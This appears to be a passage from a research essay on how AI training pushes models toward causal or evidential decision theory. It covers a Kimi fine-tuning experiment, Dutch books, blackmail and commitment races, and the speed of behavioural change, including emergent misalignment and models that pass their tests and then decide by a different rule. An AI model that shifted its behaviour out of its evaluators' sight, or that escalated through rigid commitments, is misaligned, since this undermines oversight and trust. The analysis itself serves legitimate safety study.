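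The shift in Kimi's opinions was far from complete, even though its choices in the training stories had become uniform. Its EDT-only answers fell from about 69 to about 47, which is still more than a third of the benchmark. On the question about LessWrong's preference for one-boxing, its share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, so it still chose EDT about three times out of four.

One commenter offered a simpler explanation for the change in opinion. A lot of writing on the prisoner's dilemma links CDT with defection, so a model that has learned to defect may start to name CDT by association. The benchmark can't easily rule this out, because many of its questions discuss the theories openly. Stories that disguise the predictor problem would be a better test. If the trained model also claimed the wholesaler's $1 rebate more often in a story that never mentions prediction puzzles, association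 with the word "CDT" would be a less likely explanation.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the training to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they think it very unlikely that a developer would train a commercial model on such obvious twin dilemmas. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although there may also be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of the effect's size in such settings, and they think that directly training the attitudes a developer wants might easily override it. They suggest that one team next build a more realistic version of the experiment and another try to counteract the effect. One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less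 likely to adopt it elsewhere.

Released models don't show the effect yet. More capable models have leaned further towards EDT, and one of DTBench's developers takes this as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training. That seems plausible, but if it's right, the trend is weak evidence about models that do get this training.

### Why learners that value actions take two boxes

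The theory behind the experiment predates today's language models. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward that follows each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy, which is its probability of choosing each action, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box.

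| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for two boxes | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one in every row, so the learner does it more and more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the learner's overall average falls towards 5, whereas an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

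Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best available given that it has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take two boxes. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the two players are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone. In the twin dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is therefore to defect.

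The result holds only if the learner's estimates become accurate, it increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, and it keeps trying every action. A learner that stops exploring only has to rate the actions it still takes as equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always takes one box. A one-boxing habit can therefore survive if the model never tries two-boxing, just as unanimous cooperation survives in the Kimi set-up.

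The predictor must also respond to the agent's probabilities. If it instead forecasts the act itself and is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns an average of 9 and taking two earns 6, so an ordinary learner comes to prefer one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) similarly reports that basic learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma settle on the action with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can make choices that are random for practical purposes while anyone with its source code can estimate how likely each choice is.

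Some learners never converge on a policy in the Death in Damascus problem. An agent must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that always has one favourite action, apart from occasional experiments, can't adopt that policy.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one available, as mixing evenly is in Death in Damascus. But a problem can have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose two copies each get a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so a model that starts with a strong habit of choosing B can keep it, even though A gives twice the reward and no decision theory prefers B once the copies can expect to match.

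Bell and colleagues didn't analyse policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's probabilities directly without learning a value for each action. The Kimi experiment used such a method, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The calculation with 16 answers shows why the result is similar. All the answers come from the same weights, so comparing them can't show what would happen if the weights changed.

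### When repeating what paid leads to EDT

An earlier argument seems to point the other way. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-type problems and does whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems, which psychologists call the law of effect. He shows that such an agent behaves as EDT recommends, because a high average reward after an act makes taking that act evidence of high reward, and EDT chooses acts on that basis.

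Kimi's training also reinforced choices that had led to high reward, yet it moved the model towards CDT. The direction depends on which past choices the training method compares. Suppose one model cooperates 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and each plays many games against its own copies.

| | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Model that cooperates 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.8 |
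| Model that cooperates 10% of the time | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both models' games together | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Within each model's games, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating. In the combined record, cooperating earns more, because nine-tenths of the cooperative choices come from the model whose copies usually cooperate. A new model that learned to imitate whichever choice earned more in the combined record would cooperate, while one that learned from either model's games alone would defect.

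Oesterheld's argument therefore requires a record in which the agent's choice varies together with the prediction or the copy's choice. Bell and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of what the learner evaluates. In the work that leads to EDT, the learner gives a value to whatever it chooses, such as a whole policy, whereas in their work it chooses a policy but gives values to individual actions.

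### How often like must meet like

In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), the philosopher Brian Skyrms described this effect in evolution. If individuals tend to meet others of their own type, natural selection can favour a strategy that does worse than its rival against every possible opponent.

Simple algebra gives the amount of matching that cooperation needs in the fairground dilemma. Suppose a fraction x of the population cooperates. With probability r (the degree of assortment), a player meets its own type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)x. A cooperator earns twice its partner's probability of cooperating, minus 1, and a defector earns twice its partner's probability. The difference is

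2[r + (1 − r)x] − 1 − 2(1 − r)x = 2r − 1.

Cooperation therefore spreads when r is above one half, however common it is at first. In the combined record of the two models, a cooperator's partner cooperates 82% of the time and a defector's partner cooperates 18% of the time, so r is 0.64 and cooperation spreads. Answers from a single set of weights are independent draws, so r among them is essentially zero.

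An analysis in the Kimi note implies that the same threshold applies to an EDT agent that is unsure of its own habits. Suppose the agent and its copy cooperate at the same rate, and the agent thinks every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it cooperates, its estimate of the rate rises to 2/3, and if it defects, the estimate falls to 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. For EDT to recommend cooperating, the two estimates would have to differ by more than 1/2, but they differ by only 1/3. Defection by such an agent is therefore weak evidence that training has taught it CDT.

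### Scoring whole policies, teams or judgements

A developer could make the copy's behaviour change along with the model's by scoring policies instead of answers. Commenters on the Kimi experiment suggested evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to a model's weights and then moves the weights towards the versions that score best. Suppose one changed version cooperates 80% of the time and another 70%. Against exact copies of themselves, they earn 0.8 and 0.7, so training moves towards cooperation. This requires each copy to have the same changes as the version it plays, because against the original model, which cooperates 75% of the time, the two versions earn 0.7 and 0.8, and training moves towards defection.

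Evolution strategies might favour FDT or UDT over EDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, say that rescue is worth 10, payment costs 1, and the driver's probability of rescuing the model equals the model's probability of paying her once rescued. Ordinary RL compares the runs in which she rescues it. The model scores 9 in the runs where it pays and 10 in the runs where it doesn't, so it learns to keep the money, and she stops rescuing it. Evolution strategies compare whole policies. A policy of paying 80% of the time scores an average of 0.8 × (10 − 0.8) = 7.36, and a policy of paying 70% of the time averages 6.51, so the model learns to pay, which FDT recommends and EDT doesn't.

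A learner can also reason about policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result from Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For simple Newcomb-type problems, it implements an agent that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of possible probabilities.

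Giving each copy the pair's total reward is easier, and one commenter thought AI companies probably do something like it when they train teams of agents. The total is s + o, which rises when the model cooperates, even if the copy's behaviour stays fixed. In the group of 16, cooperators would average 1.73 and defectors 0.8.

But this reward doesn't favour EDT over CDT. A CDT agent that wants the team to do well will also cooperate, and it will still take two boxes from a predictor, who isn't on the team. Some commenters expected the model's opinions to move away from CDT anyway, because most of the theories it has read about that recommend cooperating with a copy are rivals to CDT. Others thought it would learn a narrower habit, such as asking what its developer would want all its copies to do. Settling this would take an experiment, and a version of the Kimi experiment with the team's total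 as the reward could do it.

Developers also use people or other models to judge answers. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's choices when the overseer gives the rewards. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received and rewards it accordingly, the agent's decision theory determines whether it takes one box or two.

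If the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the money, the overseer's decision theory determines which choice the agent makes. An overseer who uses EDT will give one-boxing a reward of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The agent's choice now causes its reward, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer who uses CDT will always give two-boxing $1,000 more, so even an EDT agent takes both. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands how the overseer assigns rewards, so the analysis leaves out the learning process. Still, a developer who asks a language model to grade another model's reasoning about copies is in much the same position as this overseer, and might pass on the grader's decision theory without noticing.

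### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) object that standard RL treats an agent as separate from the world it acts in, and that it improves the agent's behaviour using old data, although the other agents in that data may have changed since. Their embedded agents instead use one set of beliefs to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. Such an agent can notice that similar agents, including its copies, behave similarly, and treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

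In the payoff formula, an embedded agent replaces the single value of o with two predictions, one for the case where it cooperates and one for the case where it defects. It cooperates if the first exceeds the second by more than one half. Facing an exact copy, it expects the two choices to match, so the predictions are close to 1 and 0 and it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as reasoning in line with EDT.

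Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how it resembles the others. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the possibilities each agent considers from the start must include the true description of the world, including all the agents. This condition is hard to meet because the description must cover the other agents' beliefs about the agent itself. It can be met for idealised agents that consider every computable world and give simpler ones more weight. Worlds with similar agents take less information to describe, so these agents expect some similarity by default.

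The guarantee is only that an agent's policy fits its beliefs, so it doesn't ensure cooperation in every case. An agent would defect if it believed its choice was no evidence about its copy's choice. The theory is also far from current practice. Language models do have one of its ingredients, since a model that has learned to continue text can predict both its own next action and the world's response. But as Meulemans and colleagues point out, developers usually use that predictor only as a starting point for RL, which then learns from past rewards in the usual way.

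The table lists what each set-up favours when the stated conditions hold.

| Training set-up | Behaviour it favours | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one set of weights, graded against one another | defects against a copy | CDT |
| A learned value for each action, with continued exploration and a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities | takes two boxes | CDT |
| A learned value for each action, with a predictor that forecasts the act itself | takes one box | EDT or FDT |
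| Imitation of the better-paid choice across many different policies | cooperates if assortment is above one half | EDT |
| Whole policies, scored against exact copies of themselves | cooperates, and pays the driver | FDT or UDT |
| The pair's total as each copy's reward | cooperates with a copy | any of them, given a shared goal |
| A judge who sees only the choice | whatever the judge's formula rates highest | the judge's |
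| Planning with predictions of one's own actions | cooperates with a known copy | EDT |

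## Which decision theory exploitation by others favours

If a system's losses to other agents feed back into its training, that training should favour the decision theory whose followers lose least. Which theory that is depends on the offers people make, because a clever counterparty can design an offer that exploits followers of any of the leading theories.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. The buyer and seller both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

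A buyer finds $3 in a box only if the seller was wrong, so buying a box loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). EDT and FDT therefore recommend buying neither box.

CDT values each box by what the buyer believes before choosing. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

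(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1,

so at least one box has an even chance or better of being full, and looks worth $1.50 or more. The CDT buyer pays $1 for it and loses 25 cents on average. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can also make the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer forecasts its own Tuesday choice as it would any other event, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays the 20. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An agent that used EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would use CDT on Tuesday, so a system with mixed decision habits can lose money in the same way.

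### How defenders of CDT respond

The seller only has to predict a CDT agent slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict one well enough. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, one box still looks worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, but the box he takes holds about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Predicting a computer program can be easier, because a seller who has its code can run it on the offer beforehand.

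The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin, which earns 50 cents on average if the seller can't foresee the result and fills only one box. However, CDT never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of the options it chooses between, so a buyer can follow CDT without ever tossing one. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. Randomising then causes a loss, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer goes back to picking a box. Language models do sample their answers at random, but that protects a model only if it picks each box equally often. If it picks box 1 in 60% of samples, a seller who knows this can still exploit it.

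In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack. He thinks an agent should judge its options by its beliefs at the moment of choice, and that those beliefs should reflect its own leanings. If the buyer leans towards box 1, it should expect box 1 to be empty, which makes box 2 look better. Leaning towards box 2 has the opposite effect, and leaning towards neither makes both look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided, and that it will make a profit if the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends. If she can foresee it, even indecision is unstable. He finds it intuitively better not to buy, but allows that the norms of rationality may give no answer. That may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but this defence doesn't establish what a deployed system will do.

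Updating on one's leanings works better when a good choice is stable. In a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and earns $1 if she foresaw no press. Afterwards the agent can bet that the predictor was right, which wins 50 cents or loses $1.50. An agent that presses and then bets loses 50 cents whatever she predicted. CDT seems to recommend this to an agent that starts out 70% sure that the predictor foresaw a press. But Schwarz argues in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the agent shouldn't still be 70% sure after deliberating. Not pressing is the best stable choice, and an agent that settles on it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, takes the bet and wins 50 cents.

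The same kind of updating produces the loss in a case by Dmitri Gallow. A CDT agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next, and a $100 debt in the one before. If the agent plans to keep its box, it should expect $100 in the next one, so it wants to swap. If it plans to swap, it should expect its present box to hold the debt, so it still wants to swap. It therefore swaps and ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, where the set-up favours EDT agents. He may be right that the CDT agent made no mistake, but it still loses money.

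### Bets against evidential decision theorists

EDT agents can lose to a bookmaker when one choice is evidence about other choices like it. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, because she was going to wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

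Suppose that each time she wakes, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $1 on tails. If she always buys, she buys twice after tails and once after heads, so on Sunday she would expect to break even at a price of 67 cents. The table shows the most she will pay when she wakes.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| EDT | 67 cents | 80 cents |

An EDT agent counts the bet twice after tails, because buying now is evidence that she also buys on the other day. A thirder already accounts for the extra awakening in her probabilities. Beauty therefore pays the break-even price if she makes exactly one of these adjustments, and a bookmaker can exploit her if she makes both or neither. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) credits the general result to Rachael Briggs, who proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers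 are both immune to Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this kind of pairing to defend halfers, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops that assumption. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

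| | Grey | Opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2 | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 looks good to everyone, since its average payout is 21. In a white room, halfers and thirders agree that the chance of "opposite" is 2/3. A CDT agent values bet 2 at (2/3) × 33 = 22 and declines it. An EDT agent takes her purchase in the white room as evidence that she also buys in the black one, so she expects to gain

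(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4.

She buys and is certain to lose 2 overall. Her mistake is to count the winning purchases in black rooms but leave out the losing ones, because a black room followed by a grey one is impossible once she has seen white.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer replies that the story can include a brain examination showing that colour doesn't affect her decisions. She could also use EDT only when her acts are evidence about the environment, such as the contents of a predictor's boxes. Conitzer's argument doesn't apply to this restricted version, but he doubts that the restriction is coherent.

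This exploitation doesn't require memory loss either. Conitzer shows that two people who think alike, sit in separate rooms and share an account would accept the same losing bets. Instances of one language model serving different customers for the same owner fit that description better than most people do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer list a betting case from Frank Arntzenius as an example of EDT's inconsistency over time. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time, and an agent must bet on one of them each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a reliable forecaster tells the agent only whether it will win the bet. If the forecast is a win, an EDT agent would rather win $2 than $1, and if it is a loss, the agent would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game.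 Backing the Yankees, as CDT recommends, earns an average of 70 cents a game.

Without the forecast, the EDT agent would back the Yankees too, so it would pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear it. Defenders of EDT can reply that the forecast changes what the agent's choice is evidence of, so the agent's preferences before and after hearing it may reasonably differ. Someone who can forecast the games is also unlikely to make money this way, because they could bet on the games themselves.

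Sending a message may be a more practical way to exploit an agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI trader that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for his honesty has the trader's source code and can word a demand so that paying it is evidence against a scandal, much like the termite letter. An EDT trader pays, and the researcher collects the money if there is no scandal, which is the likely case.

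### Paying for treatment already received

UDT agents decline both the seller's boxes and Conitzer's bet 2, since a policy of always buying the bet loses 3 on average, as calculated before the experiment. But they will pay for good treatment they have already received if they think they got it because someone predicted they would pay, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. FDT agents can do the same, so anyone who can create that belief can get them to pay.

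In an everyday example from the comments on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, then asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she paid $20 only because she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and that she would otherwise have paid $10. CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $9. FDT recommends returning it, because on FDT's calculation Fred ends up with $11 if he returns it and $10 if he keeps it.

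However, Fred needs to be very sure that her story is true. If it is true with probability c, a policy of returning the money leaves him with $11 either way, while a policy of keeping it leaves him with an average of 10c + 20(1 − c) dollars. Returning the money is better only if c is above 0.9. If other people learn that he pays, more of them will invent such stories, and a good policy has to account for that.

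Blackmail raises the same issue. Schwarz considers someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. He thinks it would be insane to refuse just because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, since this person already faces it. The defence of FDT is that a policy of refusing removes the incentive for blackmail, because a blackmailer who foresees a refusal gains nothing from the threat. Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents, but he doesn't accept this as the test of a decision theory. Selection by losses depends on this kind of average.

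The defence depends on blackmailers responding to the agent's policy. Suppose a secret would cost an agent $100,000 if it came out, and 1% of potential blackmailers threaten everyone regardless of what they foresee. Refusing every demand then costs an average of $1,000 per potential blackmailer. Paying any demand below $1,000 saves little, because the other 99% will foresee this and ask for $999. If the indiscriminate 1% ask for only $1, the agent does best to pay $1 and refuse anything higher. Schwarz accepts that FDT may recommend paying $1 to a sufficiently fallible blackmailer, but he maintains that it recommends refusing a highly reliable one.

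A predictor can also reward other theories. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a demon who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents who would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so habitual two-boxers get $1,001,000 and habitual one-boxers get $1,000. But nobody makes money when one-boxers get less, so an exploiter has no reason to set up this case.

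### Racing to commit first

An agent gains most from a policy of refusal if the other side learns of it before making its own commitments. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can push agents to commit too early. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If one has irrevocably committed to taking $9, a selfish CDT agent will accept the remaining $1. If both commit to $9 before learning about each other, neither gets anything.

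Which agent comes first in such a race depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent has an incentive to do this early, before it has thought through the consequences. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair bargain. One makes a demand it considers reasonable, the other sees it as bullying, and they end up at war. A policy of refusing can therefore deter exploitation but still lead to disaster when two agents refuse different things.

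Kokotajlo isn't certain that races to commit are a large problem, but he expects commitment to be easier for AI systems than for people because they can alter their code. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that credible commitments could also help AI systems cooperate, for example if each commits to cooperating only with an agent that has made the same commitment. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself also has reason to make such commitments, so a race to commit doesn't specifically favour agents that started with UDT.

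### Resistance to the offers people make

The table shows how unmodified, selfish agents respond to these offers, assuming that the CDT agent judges the boxes by its initial beliefs.

| Offer | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes filled against the buyer's predicted choice | buys and loses | declines | declines |
| Conitzer's bet 2 | declines | buys and loses | declines |
| Message that makes paying evidence against a scandal | refuses | pays | refuses |
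| Threat from a reliable blackmailer | pays | pays | refuses |
| Alice's request for $9 | refuses | refuses | pays if more than 90% sure of her story |

Exploitation by sellers of boxes would favour EDT over CDT, while exploitation by bookmakers who deal with many instances of one model would favour CDT over EDT. But both kinds favour only agents that turn down the offers they actually receive, and an agent can do that without changing its decision theory.

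Suppose a developer gives a CDT agent one extra rule: never buy from someone who has predicted your choice better than chance. The agent now buys neither box, as an EDT agent would. It also refuses to pay 20 cents on Monday, because it knows it won't buy on Tuesday. An exploiter who makes only these offers can't distinguish it from an EDT agent, and it no longer loses money in a way that would give its developer a reason to change it further. The rule doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to buy, so the agent still takes both boxes there.

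Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a more principled change with the same result. The buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by whichever is worst for that option. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one under every distribution, so the buyer still takes both.

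Changing an agent's values can also have the same effect as changing its decision theory. For example, a CDT agent can cooperate with its copy because it values the copy's payoff. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, so a blackmailer who can predict this leaves it alone.

A crude rule would miss profits if the offers were more varied. Suppose another seller puts $3 in the box she expects the buyer to choose and is right 90% of the time. Buying earns $1.70 on average, so an EDT agent buys, but the extra rule forbids the CDT agent from buying. If the developer notices the missed profit, the easiest repair is to limit the rule to sellers who fill the boxes they expect the buyer to leave. The CDT agent will then buy from the friendly seller as long as it thinks one of her boxes has more than a one-in-three chance of being full. It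 now makes the same choices as the EDT agent with both sellers, but it still cuts its price against a copy at the fair.

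## Whether the change would be gradual or sudden

The causal agent in that example changes through small repairs, one kind of seller at a time. A change of decision rule may not always be that slow. Tests on an early version of a system are a fair guide to later versions if the change is slow, but if it is sudden, a system could pass its tests and soon afterwards decide by a different rule.

### Sudden by which clock

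A change is sudden during training if nearly all of it happens in a small part of the run. It is sudden between model generations if one release decides by habit and the next by a rule. It is sudden within a deployed system if the system thinks over its habits and adopts a rule in one conversation or one edit to its own instructions.

The same change can look gradual to a developer and sudden to users. Users see only released models, so a change that took half a training run reaches them all at once. A developer who saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from different points in the run, can see how long it took. But checkpoints won't show a change that happens when a deployed system edits its own instructions.

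### Small updates and competing habits

Each training step changes a model's weights only a little, which is the main reason to expect a gradual change. Suppose a general rule decides a share x of cases and older habits decide the rest. If the rule scores slightly better, its share might follow the logistic equation,

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x),

where s is the rule's selection advantage per step. The time it takes to grow from share a to share b is then

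(1/s) · [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))].

With an advantage of 0.1 per step, the rule takes about 92 steps to go from 1% to 99% of cases, and about 44 of those steps take it from 10% to 90%. Someone who tests the model every ten steps would get four or five readings between 10% and 90%. Someone who tests it every 100 steps might find the rule in almost no cases in one test and in almost all cases in the next.

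Reinforcement learning could make the middle stretch look more abrupt. A model learns only from the answers it writes, and it seldom writes one that uses a rare rule. Suppose a single number, the log-odds of using the rule, controls the model's behaviour, and training follows the expected reward. The log-odds then rise at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), so the share grows as

dx/dt = k·x²(1 − x)².

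The table uses k = 0.4, which makes the two equations agree when the rule decides half the cases.

| Steps needed | 1% to 10% | 10% to 90% | 90% to 99% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic equation | 24 | 44 | 24 | 92 |
| Learning from the model's own answers | 237 | 66 | 237 | about 540 |

The middle stretch takes almost half the total time under the first equation but only about an eighth under the second. Smooth training can therefore look like a long wait followed by a quick change.

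*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* includes a sample transcript from halfway through the 70-step run that looks like an intermediate stage. Like the first transcript, it contains both the dominance argument and the argument that two copies will choose alike, but it also mentions causal decision theory by name. This fits a gradual change, though a single transcript is weak evidence.

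### A general solution that grows out of sight

The best-known sudden change in a neural network is grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of problems with exact answers. A network could fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, then solve the new ones perfectly after much more training.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a neural network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon memorized those, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then it had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add two numbers by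 combining their rotations.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the network's error after removing everything except the frequencies the algorithm uses, and again after removing only those frequencies. Both measures moved steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general algorithm alongside its memorised answers, and finally lost those answers because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The jump came in the last phase, when the algorithm was already in place.

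A language model's decision rule could form in the same way. The fairground model might keep giving its habitual answers while a general procedure for dealing with copies and predictors developed in its weights. Its choices would change only once that procedure outweighed the habits. But grokking happens in special conditions. The network sees the same few examples thousands of times, one algorithm fits them all, and a penalty on large weights favours the solution that needs smaller ones. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without such a penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale language-model training.

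The steady measures are also less useful for prediction than they seem. Nanda and colleagues derived them from the finished network, so they could not have used them to forecast the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) goes further and argues that such a jump can't be calculated in advance from the small changes that lead to it. That may be too pessimistic, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for early warnings from inside a network is still retrospective.

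Language models undergo at least one fairly abrupt internal change during training, the formation of induction heads. These components look back to an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it, so after "A B C A B" they predict "C". In the models that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, they formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models' use of context improved sharply at the same time. The overall training loss showed only a small bump. A developer who watched only the loss could easily miss a change in decision rule too.

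### Abrupt shifts during narrow fine-tuning

Most evidence about fast changes in broad behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in a deliberately small set-up.

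Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They looked for an internal sign of the transition by checking whether the path of the weights changed direction sharply. For example, a pair of weights that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) makes a right-angled turn. They found a turn at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment or reappear in later rounds of training.

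Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and examined their behaviour across checkpoints. Only two models became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. In one run of the larger of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed up to step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task. That share also averaged 93% across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared.

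*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a smoother pattern. In most of its runs, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. Both findings could be right. If each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment, much of it can appear after the task score has nearly reached its maximum, because the loss can keep halving. The onset in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs also depends partly on their definition, which places it after the last checkpoint with no statistically significant decline.

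These experiments concern harmful answers, so they show only that narrow training can shift broad behaviour within a few dozen steps. But they raise the possibility that, in the Kimi experiment, the model's choices in the training stories settled well before its opinions on other problems did. Someone who checked only the stories would then have thought the change was over too soon. Running DTBench on checkpoints throughout the run, and on some from after step 70, would show whether this happened.

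### A change of rule in one act

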